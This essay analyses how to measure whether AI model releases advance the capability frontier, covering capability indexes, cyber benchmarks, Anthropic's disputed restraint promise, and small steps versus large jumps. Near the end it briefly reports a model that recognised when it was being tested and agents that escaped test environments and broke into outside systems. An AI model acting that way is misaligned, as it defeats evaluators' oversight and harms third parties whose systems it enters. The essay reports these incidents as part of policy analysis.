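Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year on their scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 0.046 units a month. They put GPT-5 at 2.65, o3 at 2.51, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and the first GPT-4 at 1.60. These figures give the following results for GPT-5.

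| GPT-5 compared with | Gain in index units | Months of ordinary progress | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.05 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.56 | 12 | 5 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 0.14 | 3 | 4 |

Many commentators called GPT-5 incremental when it came out. It was incremental compared with o3, which customers had been using since April, because it added about three months of progress in a little under four months. But the trend predicts a step of that size for a four-month gap. A jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which some people expected from a whole new version number, would have required two years of progress since the spring.

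Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 overstates its progress, making it look seven months ahead of trend, because GPT-4.5 was never the best model on this index. The earlier o1 model had scored 2.28. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, progress seems slightly slower than trend, though at the lower end of the estimated rate the gain equals 28 months of progress, almost exactly the time that passed.

Time horizons lead to a similar conclusion. They doubled roughly every six months both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and Epoch AI judged both increases to be consistent with the long-run trend. The second increase was smaller, at 25-fold compared with 36-fold, but it also took less time, at 29 months compared with about 33.

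Epoch AI also compared the two jumps on benchmarks that were prominent at the time and found large gains in both. This evidence is weaker because Epoch deliberately favoured tests that the older model had struggled with, which left the newer one plenty of room to improve. It also counted raw percentage points, although a rise from 90% to 95% is arguably harder to achieve than one from 50% to 55%. On some tests it had no results for the original GPT-4, so it used later versions, in one case a substantial update from April 2024. This substitution understates the gain to GPT-5 and shows how incremental releases make the baseline for measuring the next major release less clear.

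### Mythos Preview and hacking

In June 2026, Epoch AI applied these methods to a disputed release, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had claimed was a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a specialised index, using a modified form of the same equation. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

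Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. Epoch found two reasons for the disagreement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so even a much better model could score only slightly higher. The gap between the two models became clear once researchers published harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

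These benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can exploit a flaw already described to it. Finding unknown flaws is a different skill, and Epoch knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for it, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 notable organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited networking software whose maintainers had reportedly already used other AI scanners. Epoch concluded that the advance was large in exploiting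 flaws but uncertain in finding them. The model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model separately. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up over earlier frontier models in a field that was already improving rapidly. This is compatible with Epoch's result, because a model can be ahead of a steep trend without breaking from it.

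Wiblin argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a model's absolute ability and the general trend matter more than its lead over other models for deciding how society should respond. This is right about danger, since a bank that a new model can break into is no safer because last month's model could break into it too. But a promise not to advance the frontier is about the lead, so anyone judging that promise has to measure the lead.

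### When the trend itself speeds up

Describing a release as "months ahead of trend" assumes that the trend is stable. Epoch AI found that three of the four measures it examined had accelerated. All three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error.

The most detailed study of a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen people. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

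The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's result that scores had been climbing faster since October 2025, with a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had thus made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

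This result depends considerably on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

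The estimate also depends on the date at which the analyst splits the data. In Anthropic's own estimates for Mythos Preview, made in the spring, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, a factor of 1.86, when the break was at Claude Opus 4.5. Moving the break one release later, to Opus 4.6, raised the factor to 4.28, because a single large step then dominated the short period after the break.

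The estimated rate also depends on whether internal models are included. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz notes that anyone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the rate had otherwise stayed the same.

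METR said its estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The estimate might instead be too low if Anthropic soon automates more of its research. Readers cannot weigh these possibilities properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

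The company's earlier public wording was vaguer still. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR used the private version of the same document to calculate a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. That is indistinguishable from 2 given the margins of error, but a reader would take "not yet 2" to mean a noticeably smaller number.

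The faster the trend, the less time a given gain represents. A gain of 8 index points equals about six months of progress at 15.5 points a year, but just over three months at 28.8 points a year. A developer that treats the faster rate as normal can therefore describe the same release as about half the size, even though rivals and customers receive the same model.

### Whether anyone can measure the frontier

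Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's podcast that nobody can measure the frontier. The discussion followed Amodei's call for the industry to pace the frontier, which Lambert still preferred to a pause. If he is right, nobody, including the developer itself, can know whether a developer is keeping a promise to stay behind the frontier.

This goes too far as a general claim. Researchers build indexes and time horizons in different ways, but both rank models similarly and place GPT-5 far ahead of GPT-4. Epoch's work on Mythos Preview also shows that outsiders can detect a jump within one skill, and explain why others missed it, if they have enough benchmarks that models haven't saturated.

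Lambert has a strong case for small steps. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all had models in that group. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index was 0.8 points, or ten to twenty days of progress, depending on the trend used. No existing test can reliably detect a difference that small. The problem is worse for abilities such as research judgement and finding unknown software flaws, because good tests of them barely exist.

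Timing also makes a release harder to measure. A promise about releases requires a judgement before the release, when only the developer has the model and the best tests for it may not exist yet. Anthropic had to decide about Mythos Preview in April. Epoch could settle much of the argument in June because testers had by then received the right version and researchers had published harder benchmarks. The internal frontier is even harder to measure. METR had eleven weeks inside one company, with more access than any outsider had been given before, and still could not tell whether progress had sped up by a third or threefold.

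A commitment can allow for this uncertainty by stating what happens when the measurements are inconclusive. It could, for example, count a model as advancing the frontier whenever the margin of error on its score extends above the current best. This rule would include many models that are not ahead, and developers would have to run extra tests on those models or accept delays. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to treat Opus 5 as a frontier model.

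## The disputed promise behind Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The best-known argument over whether a release advanced the frontier concerns a promise Anthropic may never have made. Several people say they understood from Dario Amodei or his staff that the company would not push the public frontier forward. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as the leading model. Nobody has published a document containing the promise, so the dispute depends on a few public remarks, memories of private conversations, and how good the models were.

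### What Anthropic said in public

The closest thing to a written promise is a statement from March 2023, in which Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capabilities research, meaning work that makes models better at any sort of task, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This explains why Anthropic kept research private, but it doesn't cover which models the company would sell, and it expresses a wish, which is weaker than a commitment. Anthropic said only that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrations of frontier capabilities.

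Amodei went a little further in a podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute. He said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead, build far bigger models than other organisations or stir up hype, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". This was again an opinion about what Anthropic should do, but it describes a company near the front and not leading.

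The strongest evidence that Anthropic meant this is its decision in 2022 to hold back the first Claude. Anthropic says it trained the model that spring, and TIME reported that it was finished that summer. But that model would have been startlingly new, so the decision is weak evidence of how Anthropic viewed incremental releases.

It is also unclear how much the decision achieved. In the forum thread *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one reader suggested, without offering evidence, that word of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. The reader gave about a 30% chance that this was a substantial reason for ChatGPT's development. Another replied that OpenAI had still chosen to release ChatGPT, and that a secret model speeds up rivals less than a leaked one, which speeds them up less than a public product.

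The same thread contains the earliest written report of a more definite policy. An Anthropic employee had recently told one reader that the company wanted to stay near the front of the pack, so that its safety research would be relevant, but "not at the actual front of the pack", to avoid accelerating the race.

### What people remember being told

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's earliest funders, believed after talking to Amodei that the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch. His original post is no longer online but survives in other people's quotations. When it came up in 2024, one commenter asked whether the conversation took place before or after Anthropic adopted its RSP in September 2023, but nobody answered.

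Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, gave a date and more detail in *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a forum thread from March 2024. Branwen had discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei at some length in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT's release. As Branwen understood it, Anthropic would invest heavily in training and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but sell only "second-best models". It would wait for another company to raise the level of capability and then catch up, to avoid contributing to a race or falling so far behind that it became irrelevant.

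These two accounts describe different promises. Moskovitz's version allows a small lead as long as no single launch makes a meaningful difference, but it doesn't define "meaningful". Branwen's version rules out any lead in what the public can use, but doesn't limit what Anthropic builds in-house. Releasing a model slightly better than its best rival would therefore break the promise only in Branwen's version.

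Other people report similar impressions. Ruben Bloom, who works on the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying in 2022 that the company was less of a worry because it "commits to not push the frontier". In 2025, a critic of Anthropic wrote that Nishad Singh had the same understanding as Moskovitz. Singh is a former executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which was also an early investor in Anthropic. The claim about Singh is second-hand, and the critic did not name a source for it.

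Most of these people described the conversations publicly only after Claude 3 had made them controversial, which weakens their testimony. Branwen began his comment by noting that everyone else seemed to have the same impression, and such agreement can shape a memory. But Branwen and Moskovitz both talked to Amodei directly, and the employee's remark about the front of the pack was on record a year before Claude 3. Some version of the idea was clearly circulating, partly from inside the company.

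Investors seem to have heard something different from Anthropic, whose leaked pitch deck predicted that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Several commenters thought this was incompatible with a plan never to lead. Branwen disagreed, arguing that a company can train a superb model without selling it. Two leading developers could each keep improvements in reserve, and if a newcomer spent $10 billion to compete, they would cut prices or release the next model.

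One sceptic doubted that Anthropic could have raised billions while telling investors it would never sell a substantially better product than its main competitor. Branwen replied that OpenAI had raised even more while advising investors to treat their money as something like a donation. OpenAI's example shows that such a pitch was possible, but not that Anthropic made it. The word "anyone" also most naturally includes OpenAI.

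### What Anthropic's staff replied

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023, wrote in the Claude 3 thread that he had never had the impression, even before joining, that the company would refuse to advance the state of the art. He remembered a "more amorphous" strategy of thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. In a later discussion he attributed the rumour to an honest miscommunication that people came to describe as a promise as they repeated it.

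A critic answered that another Anthropic employee had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022, before Hubinger arrived. Hubinger replied that staff had certainly talked about being careful with releases, but that these were thoughts about strategy, not commitments. Both sides agree on much of what people said in 2022 but disagree about how binding it was.

Hubinger and others also argued that the RSP had since made it explicit that Anthropic could go as far ahead of its rivals as it liked, as long as its safeguards were adequate.

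One commenter objected that nobody reading the RSP in 2023 could have learned from it that an earlier policy had ended. The commenter had believed the promise and so took the RSP to mean that Anthropic would scale responsibly while staying at or behind the frontier. The objection is fair, because a company could easily follow both policies at once. If Anthropic meant the RSP to replace the earlier promise, it needed to tell the people relying on that promise.

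### Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 in three sizes, the largest being Opus. The company said the family "sets new industry benchmarks" and described Opus as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It also hypothesised that being at the frontier of AI development is the most effective way to steer the technology towards good outcomes. Anyone who expected Anthropic to stay behind the frontier would have read almost the opposite in these statements.

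The test results were less impressive than Anthropic's wording. The opening post of *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* showed that Anthropic had compared Opus on nearly every test with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, although OpenAI had since released improved versions called GPT-4 Turbo. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every benchmark for which the poster could find scores for both models. These included MATH, a set of competition problems on which Opus scored 60.1%, and the programming test HumanEval, on which it scored 84.9%. Anthropic did disclose that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo, but in a footnote that most readers would miss.

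The exception was GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Opus scored 50.4% and GPT-4 35.7%, according to *Claude Doesn't Want to Die*, an essay that otherwise dismissed Anthropic's claim as probably "clever marketing". People with doctorates score about 65–75% in their own fields, so Opus closed between a third and a half of the gap between GPT-4 and the experts. The GPT-4 score came from the June 2023 version. Nobody had published a score for GPT-4 Turbo, though the poster thought Opus would probably beat that too.

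Outsiders' tests put Claude 3 Opus close to GPT-4 Turbo. One commenter tested several models on 267 Connections puzzles from the New York Times, in which the player sorts words into groups. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Opus 27.3, and the next-best model, Mistral Large, 17.7. In early results from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers, users preferred Opus to the first versions of GPT-4 but not to GPT-4 Turbo.

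Opus did slightly better in practical use. The thread's original poster had written that Claude 3 "does not substantially advance" the frontier. After using it in place of GPT-4 for a full day, the poster found it noticeably better at coding and mathematical reasoning, despite its lower benchmark scores in those areas, and concluded that it advanced the frontier "at least a little". Another user found it could sometimes solve tasks that GPT-4 could not.

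Opus was therefore roughly level with the best public model overall and ahead of it in some areas. That is compatible with a promise not to advance the frontier "meaningfully". It fits less well with a promise to sell only second-best models, although Branwen's version of that promise let Anthropic catch up after others had moved ahead, and GPT-4 Turbo had been out for four months. The lead on GPQA is the hardest result to reconcile with that version, because Anthropic had gone beyond catching up.

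Anthropic's advertising caused a separate problem. One commenter argued that the company had misled either readers of its announcement, if Opus did not outperform its peers, or those who expected it to hold back, if Opus did. Others were willing to discount the announcement as ordinary marketing. But outsiders who want to hold the company to a promise have little to go on except its public statements, which rivals also read.

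People also disagreed about whether the release would speed up OpenAI. A contributor to *Was Releasing Claude 3 Net Negative* thought it put little pressure on the company because Claude 3 "isn't very far in the frontier". Mowshowitz thought at the time that OpenAI was now under much more pressure to release GPT-5 quickly. Another commenter planned to switch from ChatGPT to Claude and could imagine OpenAI reacting to losing customers this way. If the promise was meant to avoid a race, what matters is whether customers and rivals believe a model is ahead, and a slight lead with bold advertising can be enough to convince them.

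### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the "only incremental" remark

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a little over three months after Claude 3. It was a mid-sized model at a fifth of the price of Claude 3 Opus, and Anthropic said it outperformed Opus and competitors' models on a wide range of tests. This time the main comparison was with a current rival, GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May. In Anthropic's figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 59.4% to 53.6% on GPQA and by 92.0% to 90.2% on HumanEval, but trailed it by 71.1% to 76.6% on MATH.

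Those leads are small enough that they could be partly luck. The version of GPQA that Anthropic used has 198 questions, so the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, and the lead was 5.8. HumanEval has 164 questions, and the lead there was well under one standard error. The clearest gain was in programming. On Anthropic's internal test of fixing and extending real code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems and Opus solved 38%, but Anthropic published no score for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was therefore a large improvement on Anthropic's previous best model in one valuable skill, but its lead over its main rival on the standard tests was small and uneven.

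When forum users discussed whether such releases were consistent with the alleged promise, one commenter reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to the commenter, Anthropic said no and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. The commenter did not say who at the company had answered, or when.

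If the report is accurate, Anthropic thought Claude 3 was ahead, even though outsiders had excused the model on the grounds that GPT-4 Turbo beat it on most tests. The answer also shows what the company's policy was by 2024, but not what Amodei had told people in 2022.

Another commenter could imagine Anthropic's staff believing that they were keeping the commitment, "especially with a sprinkle of motivated reasoning", on the grounds that they were "only" nudging the public state of the art forward, a smaller step than those from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and GPT-4. The commenter was guessing what staff might think, and no Anthropic employee is known to have offered this defence.

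That description of the models is accurate, since neither release came close to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But that is a very demanding standard for a "meaningful" advance, because hardly any release since has improved that much on the best model then on sale. Moskovitz's wording also applies to each launch separately, so small steps could add up to a large advance without ever breaking the promise. A third commenter thought Anthropic might well have an internal definition of "meaningfully" that allowed the release, but deserved no credit for that definition until it explained it.

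### Reassessments in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 the argument was more about Anthropic's honesty than about Claude 3. A long critique published that November accused Amodei of telling many people, including prospective employees and charitable investors, that the company would not push the frontier, and then abandoning the promise without saying so. It called on Anthropic to admit that its policy had changed or explain how its releases fit the old one. The author relied partly on anonymous sources for the private conversations, so those claims are hard to check.

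By then, some Anthropic employees had said in private that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, but might have been among the company's "de facto strategic priorities at the time", according to a forum member who had raised Moskovitz's account with them at a social event. One employee agreed that Moskovitz's belief was odd, and the conversation moved on. The forum member later regretted not pursuing the subject.

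An employee replied publicly to the critique that he had a lot of non-public information supporting very different conclusions, and that several of its claims came from people he knew had lied about Anthropic. He objected more to the framing than to the underlying facts, and did not explain in that reply what Amodei had told Moskovitz. Another commenter said the critique hardly considered that leaders sometimes have good reasons to change their minds.

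One AI safety researcher thought that Anthropic had probably done the world good by pushing the frontier, but that its leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour. Someone can therefore approve of the releases and still trust the company's future promises less.

The dispute resumed in 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz saw the same pattern in both cases: people rely on an apparent commitment, the company abandons it, and staff then explain that it was never quite a promise. In 2024 he had thought that Claude 3 advanced the frontier but was "not flagrantly violating" the supposed policy, and he could not find any statement of that policy by Anthropic. By April 2026 he thought the company had "totally flat out" pushed the frontier with Claude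 Opus 4.6 and its programming tool Claude Code. He saw no sign that anyone at Anthropic had ever tried to correct the record.

The evidence for the older promise is also thin compared with that for the RSP. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's most persistent critics, said that the pause pledge had left "great receipts", whereas the evidence about the frontier was largely private and looked ambiguous from outside. The philosopher Robert Long said that Anthropic's official position did not strictly entail the frontier promise, but that the company gave a strong impression of it and benefited from that impression.

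### Broken promise, changed plan, misunderstanding or promise kept

The case for a broken promise rests mainly on Moskovitz and Branwen, who both heard from Amodei directly. Anthropic also stood to gain from being believed, because some safety-minded people would work for or fund a company only if it was not racing. But nobody has produced Amodei's exact words, and Branwen described a policy, which a company may revise, rather than a clear promise. Even if Amodei did make the promise Moskovitz describes, it is doubtful that Claude 3 broke it, though the later models that Mowshowitz cites would be much clearer breaches.

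Hubinger's explanation that there was a misunderstanding fits the lack of any public commitment. It also fits one Anthropic defender's view that the company's critics tend to treat statements of present intentions as solemn vows. The explanation works well for people who heard the rumour at second or third hand, but badly for Moskovitz and Branwen, two very different people who had no chain of intermediaries to garble the message. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic left the mistake uncorrected after March 2024, when one public sentence would have cleared it up.

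Anthropic arguably kept its promise with Claude 3, if the promise was Moskovitz's version and "meaningfully" means something like a generational jump. The main evidence against this is Anthropic's own reported view that Claude 3 was noticeably beyond the state of the art. Claude 1 and Claude 2 were both weaker than GPT-4, which is consistent with the promise but also with Anthropic being unable to build anything better. Because "meaningfully" is undefined, the company can decide after each launch what it meant, which leaves the people who relied on the promise with very little assurance.

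A change of plan explains more of the evidence than any of these. Nearly all the datable conversations took place in 2022, when Anthropic was holding back a model. In March 2023 it still justified releasing Claude by saying that the gap with the public state of the art had narrowed. By March 2024 it was advertising its lead, and it reportedly told a commenter that it had no policy against having one. One participant in the Claude 3 thread guessed that the plan changed in late 2022 or early 2023, after ChatGPT had started the race that restraint was meant to prevent. That would have been a respectable reason, but Anthropic never announced a change, and some people who had supported it because of the original plan learned of the change from an advertisement.

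## Many small steps compared with one large jump

Anthropic's critics and defenders both assumed that nudging the frontier forward is better than moving it a long way at once. The case for treating small releases as a form of restraint has three premises:

- Each small release adds little risk.
- The risks of separate releases simply add up, so a series of them is no more dangerous than the sum of its parts.
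- If one developer did not take a step, another soon would.

If all three premises are true, a developer that releases in small steps adds little danger beyond what the world would have faced anyway. Each premise holds for some releases but not in general.

### Why small gains can carry large risks

Most updates to a chatbot probably add little risk. But a small improvement can matter a lot when a dangerous task has many stages and the model has to get every one right. Suppose an attack has 50 stages. A model that completes each stage 95% of the time will finish the whole attack in about 8% of attempts (0.95^50). If its success rate per stage rises to 98%, it will finish 36% of attempts. A gain of three percentage points on a benchmark of single stages would therefore mean that the model completes the whole attack nearly five times as often.

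Something similar happened with Claude in 2026, when Opus 5 followed Opus 4.8 after about two months. The release hardly moved Anthropic's own frontier, but the number of complete attacks on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Customers who upgraded therefore had a much more capable hacking tool whenever the safeguards failed.

Even if risks simply add up, dividing a large advance into small ones makes it safer only if something useful happens between the steps. Suppose each release has an independent 0.5% chance of causing a serious accident. The risk of at least one such accident is then about 6% over twelve releases and 39% over a hundred.

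The total risk from a series of small releases is sometimes smaller than the sum of their separate risks, because software companies can use one model to find and repair flaws before a stronger one arrives. But abilities can also combine. A model that can find unknown flaws and a model that can exploit known ones are each less dangerous than one that can do both.

Often the most persuasive argument for taking a step is that someone else would take it. A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 forum post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, thought whether this is true was the main question in judging work that might speed up AI. Building something dangerous in a controlled setting is easy to justify if people are about to build it anyway, and much harder if they aren't. The commenter added that nobody knows in advance what others will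 try, and that the reasoning gets trickier when developers base decisions on what they expect of each other. If every developer goes ahead because it expects the others to, their predictions come true only because they all made them.

### A ratchet with no broken promises

Suppose two developers have equally good models, and each promises never to release a model more than 5% better than the other's best. They take turns releasing a model every two months. If both start at 100, the first developer releases a model at 105, the second releases one at 110.25, and after twelve releases the public frontier is at 100 × 1.05^12, or about 180. The frontier has risen about 80% in two years, even though both developers kept their promises.

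The percentages make sense for time horizons, which have a true zero, but not for a capability index. If the frontier started at 10-hour tasks, it would end at 18-hour tasks.

After the first round, each new model is 5% better than the rival's and about 10% better than the developer's own previous one. The twelfth model is 80% better than the models both companies started with. Only the comparison with the rival counts under the promise, and that gap is never more than 5%.

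This ratchet also shows that "someone else would do it" can be false at every step. If the first developer stopped at 105, the second could go to 110.25 but no further. Each step is possible only because of the one before it, although both developers could sincerely believe they were just keeping up.

The frontier could reach the same level in one jump if neither company released anything for two years and then one released a model at 180. This example also assumes that models can do something dangerous once they pass 150.

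| | Twelve steps of 5% | One jump of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Public frontier after one year | 134 | 100 |
| Average public frontier over the two years | 133 | 100 |
| When a public model first passes 150 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
| Level of that model | 155 | 180 |
| New models in public use before the last release | 11 | 0 |

Small steps cause much less surprise. The first dangerous model is only slightly past the danger threshold, and people have already spent two months using one just short of it. With one large jump, the first dangerous model is 20% past the threshold, and the public has seen nothing like it. But small steps produce a dangerous model six months earlier, and in the meantime both criminals and ordinary customers have better models.

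Testing has a similar trade-off. Public use of eleven models would reveal faults that laboratory tests would miss, but two months is a short time to study each one. METR's study of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, so a study that long would still be running when the next model came out. Before a jump, testers could have much longer if the developer gave them access, but they would have no experience of public use to guide them.

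The two approaches also pressure rivals differently. In the ratchet, each of the twelve releases gives the other company a reason to respond. If the developer of a large jump keeps its work secret, rivals feel little pressure for two years, and then the release may cause a shock like the one that followed ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI has argued for small steps more consistently than any other developer. Its approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release successively stronger systems and use experience with each one to prepare for the next. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI generally smarter than humans, is better than a sudden one. A gradual transition, it said, would give people and governments time to understand the technology,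 adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. Society would also face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right".

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to expect AI to go suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were right, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one in use, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

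OpenAI gives GPT-2 as an example of the older, more cautious approach. In 2019 it at first released only a smaller version of the model, because it feared that people would use the full one to generate deceptive or abusive text. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, disputes OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, arguing that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warns against concluding that OpenAI merely looked silly over GPT-2 without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake, if it was one.

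Brundage's argument is stronger. A company that releases a small version, watches what people do with it and then releases a larger one is learning from deployment, as OpenAI recommends. The GPT-2 release shows that iterative deployment can include long waits between small steps.

The approach also depends on the next model resembling the last. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are useful but not definitive. Those lessons are even less useful if a model behaves differently when people are watching. Rodriguez (2026), an interviewer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that safety researchers were testing it. OpenAI released the model even though the researchers had told the company they could not determine whether it was safe.

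Some dangers also arise before there is any release to learn from. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists incidents in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Releasing models to the public in small steps does nothing to prevent such accidents.

In its 2023 statement, OpenAI said that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans. The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared this to an oil company promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is a little harsh, since OpenAI did hold back GPT-2 and has paused training since. But it does point to a real difficulty with small steps, because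 when each release looks much like the one before, it is not obvious which one should prompt a change of course.

### The jump that restraint can store up

In two forum posts in 2023, Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, made a more general argument against holding back. If developers avoid a cheap, easy improvement, it remains available. As AI becomes more valuable, someone eventually invests in making such improvements, and many then arrive at once. Researchers call this reserve of unused progress an overhang.

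People's expectations can create an overhang too. If developers do not show what their models can do, everyone else underestimates AI for longer and then corrects more abruptly. Christiano thought ChatGPT had a large effect because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. In his view, the release of GPT-4 a few months later would have closed the gap between public perception and the models' abilities anyway.

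His July post put rough numbers on the trade-off. It was about agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, and at the time companies had invested little in improving them. Christiano guessed that speeding up their development by one day would give back about half a day later, because someone would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day of extra time is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, since safety researchers can then study the systems that matter and governments pay more attention. The net effect, measured in present-day days, is

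(days given back × value of a later day) − 1 = (0.5 × 2) − 1 = 0.

At these values, speeding up does neither good nor harm. Christiano thought anything from 0 to 0.9 days given back was reasonable, so the result ranges from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days, and he called the effect ambiguous.

The argument is therefore much weaker than the slogan that holding back only makes things worse later. Christiano noted that the average time given back across all forms of progress must be zero, because speeding everything up by a day brings powerful AI a day closer. The benefit is greatest in neglected areas and can be negative in areas that already attract heavy investment. Agents were neglected in 2023 but no longer are, so the case for releasing a slightly better coding agent today is much weaker.

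Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that the early gains were harmless. Replying to the first of the two posts, he estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Neither he nor Christiano could measure what would have happened without ChatGPT, but Christiano replied that the estimate gave one product too much credit, because many other causes were pushing in the same direction. He allowed that one could still reasonably consider the release very destructive.

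In the discussion under the July post, Habryka also objected to Christiano's view that agents were an especially safe way to build powerful AI. Christiano expected agents to work through steps that people could read and check. Habryka expected developers to train them as a whole, by trial and error on complicated tasks, which would make them hard to inspect. Developers have since moved some way in that direction. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now use more than half their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), up from a twentieth in early 2024.

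An overhang also depends on what a developer holds back. If the developer trains a much stronger model but does not sell it, the jump can happen at any time. If it does not train the model either, any later jump has to come from the chips, money and ideas accumulated in the meantime, and will take longer.

### Speed, money and hidden leads

How much time society has to adapt depends mainly on how fast the frontier rises. If each release may exceed the frontier by a fraction r, and developers release every t months, the frontier can grow by a factor of (1 + r)^(T/t) over T months. The promise in the ratchet fixes r but not t. If developers released every month instead of every two months, the same 5% promise would let the frontier more than triple in two years.

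With the two-month gap, however, the promise would be very strict by current standards. METR's time horizons have been doubling about every four months, which means growing 41% every two months and 64-fold in two years. The ratchet's 80% would be a drastic slowdown. A limit on the size of each step can therefore be a strong restraint, as long as something also limits how often the steps come.

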